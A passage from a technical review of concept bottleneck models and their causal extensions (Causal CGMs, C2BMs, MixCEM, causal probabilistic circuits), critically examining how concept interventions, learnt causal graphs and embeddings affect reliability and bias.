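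| Model | Checkmark | dSprites | CelebA | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| CEM | 103% | 100% | 106% | 100% |
| Causal CGM, both versions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% (end to end only) |

The zeros follow from the architecture and would appear with any dataset. In the small graph above, "smoker" can reach "cough" only through "cancer" and "bronchitis". When both of these are fixed, the equation for "cough" receives the same inputs whatever the value of "smoker", so it returns the same output. The paper describes this blocked flow of information as "by design".

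The CBM's poor scores also follow from its design. Each concept has a direct arrow to the label, so fixing one concept cannot block another. The test usefully confirms that the code does what the equations require, but it provides no new information about faces or hearts.

On CelebA there was also hardly any effect to block, since the end-to-end model's effect before blocking was only 0.04 points on a 100-point scale, with an uncertainty of 0.07. The description of the procedure also varies between fixing one child, all children and all descendants. Fixing a single child guarantees zero effect only if no other path exists.

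### "What if I would wear lipstick?"

One example in the paper starts from a CelebA photograph. The model's predictions include "smiling" and "high cheekbones", but not "attractive", "heavy makeup" or "wearing lipstick". The user asks, "What if I would wear lipstick?" After do(lipstick = 1), the model also predicts "attractive" and "heavy makeup". If the user adds makeup, it also predicts "big lips" and "female model".

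This seems to contradict the main text, where the model predicts lipstick *from* attractiveness. The graph there runs from smiling and high cheekbones to heavy makeup, then to attractive, then to lipstick. (Heavy makeup has the strongest influence on lipstick, as measured by the probability that lipstick would be present with it and absent without it.) Setting lipstick by hand should leave everything before it in the graph unchanged.

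The appendix suggests an explanation, because it lists two graphs for CelebA. The arrow runs from "attractive" to "lipstick" in the end-to-end graph but from "lipstick" to "attractive" in the GRaSP graph, where both concepts lead to "heavy makeup". Every change in the example follows the arrows of the GRaSP graph, so the example most likely comes from that version, though Dominici and colleagues don't specify which one they used. The match isn't perfect, because the GRaSP rules would also switch on "wavy hair" and "oval face", which stay off in the example. However, the printed rules omit the exogenous embeddings, which can change the result in an individual case.

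The example is therefore probably consistent, but the two graphs together are more instructive than the example alone. Both come from the same photographs, and the models that use them are almost equally accurate, at 78.2% and 78.4%. In one model, adding lipstick changes the prediction of attractiveness, while in the other the arrows rule this out. Each result can be correct about its own model, but neither would tell the user how lipstick would affect her own attractiveness. The authors attribute these links to known biases in CelebA.

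We can compare the learnt graph with the true one on dSprites because the authors wrote the rules that generated the data. In those rules, shape helps to determine size. GRaSP recovered this direction, but the end-to-end model learnt the reverse arrow and predicted shape from size, though its accuracy was still 99.4%.

Dominici and colleagues acknowledge this gap between the model's graph and the world. They add that missing or noisy labels can make the graph worse, and that training twice on the same data can produce two different graphs. De Felice and colleagues later set out to close the gap.

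They don't regard this last point as a defect. Whether smoking causes cancer has one true answer, but a network can predict well in many ways, and where the world is biased we may prefer a model that departs from it. A user could train several models, inspect their graphs and keep one in which gender has no path to the decision. But the inspection would cover only that trained model, so she would have to repeat it after every retraining.

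## Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models and the limits of intervention

The causally reliable concept bottleneck model (C2BM) is meant to arrange concepts in a graph that matches real causal relations. De Felice and colleagues write that earlier concept graphs capture "only associations rather than causal relations", which makes them vulnerable to misleading correlations in the data. This is partly self-criticism, since Barbiero and Termine co-wrote both this paper and the earlier one by Dominici and colleagues. The criticism is accurate, although Dominici and colleagues never claimed to find the true causes, and their model also accepts a graph from outside. The C2BM's main novelty is the source of its graph.

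### Building the graph

The pipeline has three steps:

1. If nobody has listed the concepts, a language model proposes them and an image-and-text model labels the images.
2. A search algorithm, Greedy Equivalence Search, proposes links between the concepts. It starts with none, keeps adding the link that most improves the fit to the data, and then removes links as long as that helps. Several graphs often fit equally well. Where they disagree about the direction of a link, the algorithm leaves it undirected.
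3. A language model settles each undirected link with the help of retrieved web pages and scientific abstracts. It chooses between "changing A changes B", "changing B changes A" and "neither", which deletes the link. The pipeline repeats the query ten times and takes the most frequent answer.

De Felice and colleagues tested the result on five networks whose true links they knew, because they had generated the data from them. The table counts wrong links, and the standard CBM is there for comparison, with every concept as a direct cause of the label:

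| Network | True links | Standard CBM | Search alone | Search and language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs (proteins in human cells) | 17 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance (car insurance) | 52 | 74 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 46 | 78 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder (hail forecasts) | 66 | 117 | 22 | 22 |

The search contributes most to the result on every dataset except Sachs, where the language model removes ten errors. For Sachs, the authors supplied their own documents, apparently including the 2005 paper that reported the network. Without any documents, the language model left 12 wrong links. Some of the improvement may therefore come from looking up the answer, which is a legitimate use of the literature but won't help with an unpublished graph.

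The language model is also a poor substitute for the search. When it built the whole Asia graph by itself, it made 13 errors, more than the roughly nine expected from random guessing. When it follows the search, it handles only the links that the search left undirected, so it cannot restore a link the search missed or reverse one the search pointed the wrong way.

### Predicting along the arrows

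The C2BM computes each variable as a weighted sum of its direct causes:

V_i = sum over the parents j of V_i of θ_ij(x) × V_j

In the Asia network, for instance, breathlessness depends on bronchitis and on a variable that is true if the patient has tuberculosis or lung cancer. The model multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. It predicts variables without parents, such as "smoker", directly from their exogenous embeddings.

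A small network computes the weights θ separately for each input x, using the exogenous embedding of the variable being predicted. The equation is therefore simple for any one patient, but its weights change from one patient to the next.

This flexibility keeps the model accurate. On nine tasks, its accuracy was never more than 2.2 percentage points below that of an opaque network, and on coloured digits it was 2.9 points higher. De Felice and colleagues also prove that a C2BM can approximate any function of the input, whatever its graph. If a variable has one parent, the weight on that parent can be any function of the input, so the product of the weight and the parent's value can be too.

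The same proof means that accuracy is almost no evidence that the graph is correct. When links were randomly reversed, added or removed, accuracy on Asia fell from 71.8% with 5% of the links altered to 70.2% with all of them altered, and accuracy on Sachs fell from 65.1% to 65.0%. "Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models" presents this as robustness, which is correct as far as prediction is concerned.

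The graph matters more once an expert starts correcting concepts. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* tests this by correcting randomly chosen concepts at successively deeper levels of the graph, starting with the root causes, and measuring accuracy on the variables further down. The C2BM improved more with fewer corrections than the other models, most clearly on intermediate concepts. Correcting a single concept improved accuracy on the final label about as much in the C2BM as in the other models.

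### Coloured digits and biased hiring

Two further experiments test whether the graph protects against bias. In one, the model classifies handwritten digits as odd or even. Every odd digit in the training images is green and every even digit is red or blue, but in the test images the even digits are green. All the models, including the C2BM, failed on the test images because their image encoders had learnt the colour shortcut.

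The C2BM recovered best when the researchers supplied the correct digit, reaching about 90% accuracy. Its search algorithm had linked colour to parity, but the language model had removed that link from the causal graph. But a digit determines its own parity, so a model that used only the corrected digit would score 100%. The remaining errors probably come from the weights, which the model still computes from an image with misleading colours. De Felice and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar inputs can disturb the embeddings and everything computed from them.

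The other experiment models a hiring manager who favours attractive actors by adding two attributes to the CelebA photographs. An applicant is "qualified" if she is attractive or wears both heavy makeup and lipstick, and she "should be hired" if she is qualified and has a pointy nose, which the role requires. When "qualified" was fixed, the causal concept effect of "attractive" on hiring fell to 0.0% in the C2BM, which its graph guarantees, as does the graph of a Causal CGM. In a CBM with a nonlinear label predictor, the effect barely changed, from 12.5% to 11.8%, and with a linear one it rose from 12.3% to 21.9%.

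### When is an intervention reliable?

De Felice and colleagues argue that the graph and a numerical approximation of the true equations are "sufficient to compute reliable interventions". They do not claim to recover the equations themselves. Their argument holds only if the graph is correct and no hidden factor influences two of the variables at once. The search algorithm assumes that no such factor exists.

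Suppose the concepts include "yellow fingers" and "lung cancer" but not smoking. The two occur together, so the search links them. If the language model keeps the link and points it towards cancer, do(yellow fingers = 0) lowers the predicted risk, even though cleaning someone's fingers wouldn't prevent cancer. If it deletes the link, the mistake disappears, but the concept model still can't represent smoking as the cause of both. "Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models" leaves graphs with hidden common causes and counterfactual questions to future work.

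Even a perfect graph would determine only which variables affect which, not how strongly or whether each effect is positive or negative. In an example from the paper's appendix, the model gives a patient in the Asia data a 99% probability of lung cancer but predicts that the patient is not breathless. Bronchitis pushes the prediction towards breathlessness, but the negative weight on "tuberculosis or lung cancer" outweighs it. If that weight were read as a causal effect, it would mean that lung cancer protects against breathlessness.

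The prediction itself may be correct, since some people with lung cancer breathe normally. The inputs for this dataset were made by encoding the variables' values and adding noise, so the input may well reveal that this patient is not breathless. Training rewards any weight that produces the right answer. It doesn't directly check what the weight would imply if the patient had no cancer, because the data contain each patient in only one condition.

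### Information that bypasses the concepts

The weights also create a problem for the hiring test. In simplified form, the model's equation is:

should be hired = θ1(x) × qualified + θ2(x) × pointy nose

Two applicants can have identical values for both concepts and still get different predictions, because their photographs produce different weights. If the weights depend on facial features that make someone attractive, attractive applicants can keep their advantage after the user fixes "qualified". The reported effect of 0.0% cannot rule this out, because the researchers measured it by switching the *concept* "attractive" on and off while the photograph, and therefore the weights, stayed the same. A stricter test would fix both parent concepts and compare predictions across photographs of more and less attractive people.

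This is an inference from the equations, not a measured failure, and it applies equally to Causal CGMs, whose exogenous embeddings also feed each variable. But there is good evidence that the embeddings carry a lot of information. De Felice and colleagues reduced the Asia data to two variables, smoking and breathlessness. A standard linear CBM, which had to predict breathlessness from smoking alone, scored 56.0%. The C2BM scored 70.8%, close to the opaque network's 71.0%, so nearly all of its advantage over the linear CBM must have come through the embeddings.

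A causal graph makes such a bypass hard to avoid. For instance, when the C2BM predicts breathlessness, it leaves out "abnormal X-ray", an effect of lung disease, so the X-ray evidence can reach the prediction only through the embeddings.

*The Standard Interpretable Model*, a later paper by Barbiero and colleagues, requires that fixing the concepts fixes the model's output. If a model calls an object an apple because it is small and round, changing the background should make no difference. A weighted sum whose weights depend on the rest of the image does not meet this standard, however easy it is to read for a single case.

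To avoid losing accuracy, the paper allows a second component, the residual, to use information outside the concepts under two conditions. "Isolation" means that the residual cannot affect how the concept-based part learns. The concept-based part trains on its own error, and the residual learns only to improve on that part's predictions, so switching the residual off leaves exactly the model that would have resulted without it. "Consistency" means that an intervention has the same effect with or without the residual. If setting "round" to 0 lowers the concept-based score for "apple" by 0.5, the full model's score must also fall by 0.5.

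This was tested on small language models trained on children's stories, with 623 concepts. A model restricted to concepts had a perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word) more than ten times that of an opaque model. Adding an unconstrained residual closed most of the gap, but cut the average effect of concept interventions to about a third. With an isolated residual trained for consistency, interventions had about twice the effect they had with the unconstrained residual, and predictions were the best of any interpretable model in the comparison.

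Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design, but their results support a weaker claim. When the residual is on, the concepts alone don't determine the output. Switching it off returns perplexity to roughly the level of the concept-only model. Consistency requires the residual's contribution to stay the same under every concept intervention, so no such intervention can remove a bias in the residual. An employer worried about bias based on attractiveness would have to switch the residual off and accept the less accurate model.

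### Corrections on unfamiliar inputs

Bypasses cause a more practical problem when the input differs from the training data. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici et al., 2025), which Barbiero co-wrote, examines how well corrections work on such inputs. Corrections should be most valuable here, because an expert may be able to read a noisy X-ray that confuses the model.

In a standard CBM that passes on probabilities, correcting a concept replaces the model's value with a constant, 0 or 1. Once an expert has corrected every concept for a noisy image, nothing from that image remains, and accuracy is the same as on a clean image. In a CEM, the corrected concept is still a vector computed from the noisy image. In experiments, CEMs did significantly worse on noisy images than on clean ones even after every concept had been corrected, a problem called leakage poisoning.

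Their remedy, MixCEM, splits each concept's vector into a part that is the same for all images and a part computed from the image:

concept vector = shared part + (1 − H(p)) × image part

H(p), the entropy of the concept's predicted probability p, measures the model's uncertainty. At p = 0.5 the entropy is 1, so the image part disappears. At p = 0.99 it is about 0.08, so 92% of the image part remains. Training also rewards the model for predicting the label from the shared parts alone, and randomly drops image parts so that the model learns to predict without them.

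On bird photographs with only a quarter of the usual concepts, MixCEM and the CEM both scored about 74% on clean images. With 5% of the pixels corrupted, accuracy before any correction fell to 29.7% for MixCEM and 24.1% for the CEM. The difference was larger after corrections, with MixCEM improving on the CEM's accuracy by up to about 48% on noisy animal photographs with a tenth of the concepts. On clean images, MixCEM lost at most about two percentage points of accuracy.

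The MixCEM paper also proposes a useful minimum standard: after a correction, a model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that receives only the corrected concepts. MixCEM usually met this standard on noisy images, though not on CIFAR10. It also didn't always recover its full accuracy on clean images, and an expert can't correct a concept that the noise has made unreadable. The method depends on the model being uncertain about unfamiliar inputs, so a model that was confidently wrong would still use image-specific information.

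Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did not test C2BMs or Causal CGMs. Both are probably vulnerable, because correcting a variable's causes leaves its embedding unchanged. The C2BM's 10% shortfall on the coloured digits fits this explanation.

### What number stands for "present"?

Replacing embeddings with one number per concept may not solve these problems. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that even a single number can carry information beyond its concept. Training a CBM ensures that its "bone spur" score predicts bone spurs, but it doesn't prevent the score from also reflecting the patient's age, for example.

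Corrections to a concept bottleneck model (CBM) lack a sound basis when a concept's score also depends on other things in the image. Setting "bone spur" to "present" requires choosing a score, but it is unclear what that score should be. Many CBMs convert the score to a probability with a sigmoid function, which reaches 1 only at infinity, so researchers use the 95th percentile of the model's scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". If the score also rises with the patient's age, a doctor who raises it to add a bone spur also gives the label predictor a signal that the patient is older.

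Almudévar and colleagues propose a penalty that pulls each score towards a value determined by the concept alone, 3 if it is present and −3 if it is absent. Someone correcting a concept then knows which score to enter. The penalty also removes information that the label predictor might need, so accuracy will depend more on having a complete list of concepts.

The percentile problem doesn't affect every CBM. Some pass probabilities to the label predictor, so "present" is 1, and some train the label predictor on true concept values, which prevents it from learning to use extra information in the scores. The argument is harder to answer for concept embeddings, which Almudévar and colleagues think may be even less interpretable than standard CBMs because a vector can carry more leaked information.

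### Why the parts of a CBM are not enough

Suppose that the concepts are clean and the causal graph is known. Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, show that we still can't, in general, compute the effect of an intervention from a CBM's parts. For an image x, concepts a and label y, the quantity we want is:

P(y | x, after do) = sum over a of P(y | a) × P(a | x, after do)

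The label predictor supplies the first factor. The second factor is the probability of each combination of concepts, given this image, after the intervention. By Bayes' rule, this probability depends on which images we would expect after the intervention. If the concepts are the only causes of the image, the intervention doesn't change these expectations, and the answer follows from the concept predictor and the causal graph.

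Usually, though, other things affect the image too. Age makes bone spurs more common and also changes how the rest of the knee looks. X-rays with bone spurs therefore come mostly from older patients, whereas an intervention that added spurs to randomly chosen people would produce X-rays from patients of all ages. To calculate the effect exactly, we would need a model of those images, and we have no examples to train it on.

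Chen and Zhao settle for an approximation that combines two estimates. The first comes from the concept predictor, with the corrected value written in, and uses the image but doesn't pass the correction on to other concepts. The second comes from a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that calculates exactly how the correction spreads through the causal graph but doesn't use the image. A weight α between 0 and 1 sets the circuit's influence. If a doctor has set "smoker" to 1, and the predictor gives cancer a probability of 0.2 and the circuit 0.6, the combined estimate is 0.38 with α = 0.5 and 0.56 with α = 0.9.

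They compared their model with five others, including the C2BM and the CEM, both of which Barbiero co-developed. They cited Causal CGMs but did not test them. On familiar data, the models performed similarly on three of the four datasets, with the C2BM slightly ahead on CelebA. The new model led on a digit-addition task. The differences were much larger on images rotated by 180 degrees. Rotation reduced concept accuracy on the digits from over 92% to below 20%. After one correction on the rotated digits, the new model beat the runner-up by 23%, and after two corrections on CelebA, by 24%. It also led after corrections on images altered to fool the models and on digits with misleading colours.

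Two features of the tests favoured the new model. For unfamiliar images, Chen and Zhao set α to 0.9 in advance, which assumes that the user already knows the image is unfamiliar. On familiar images, the best value in their tests was 0.3. The digit task also had a strong built-in pattern, with the second digit one more than the first in 80% of cases (0 followed 9). After a user corrects the first digit, a model can use this pattern to predict the second without using the image. On the rotated images, accuracy kept rising as α increased to 1, where the model doesn't use its own concept predictions for anything the user hasn't corrected.
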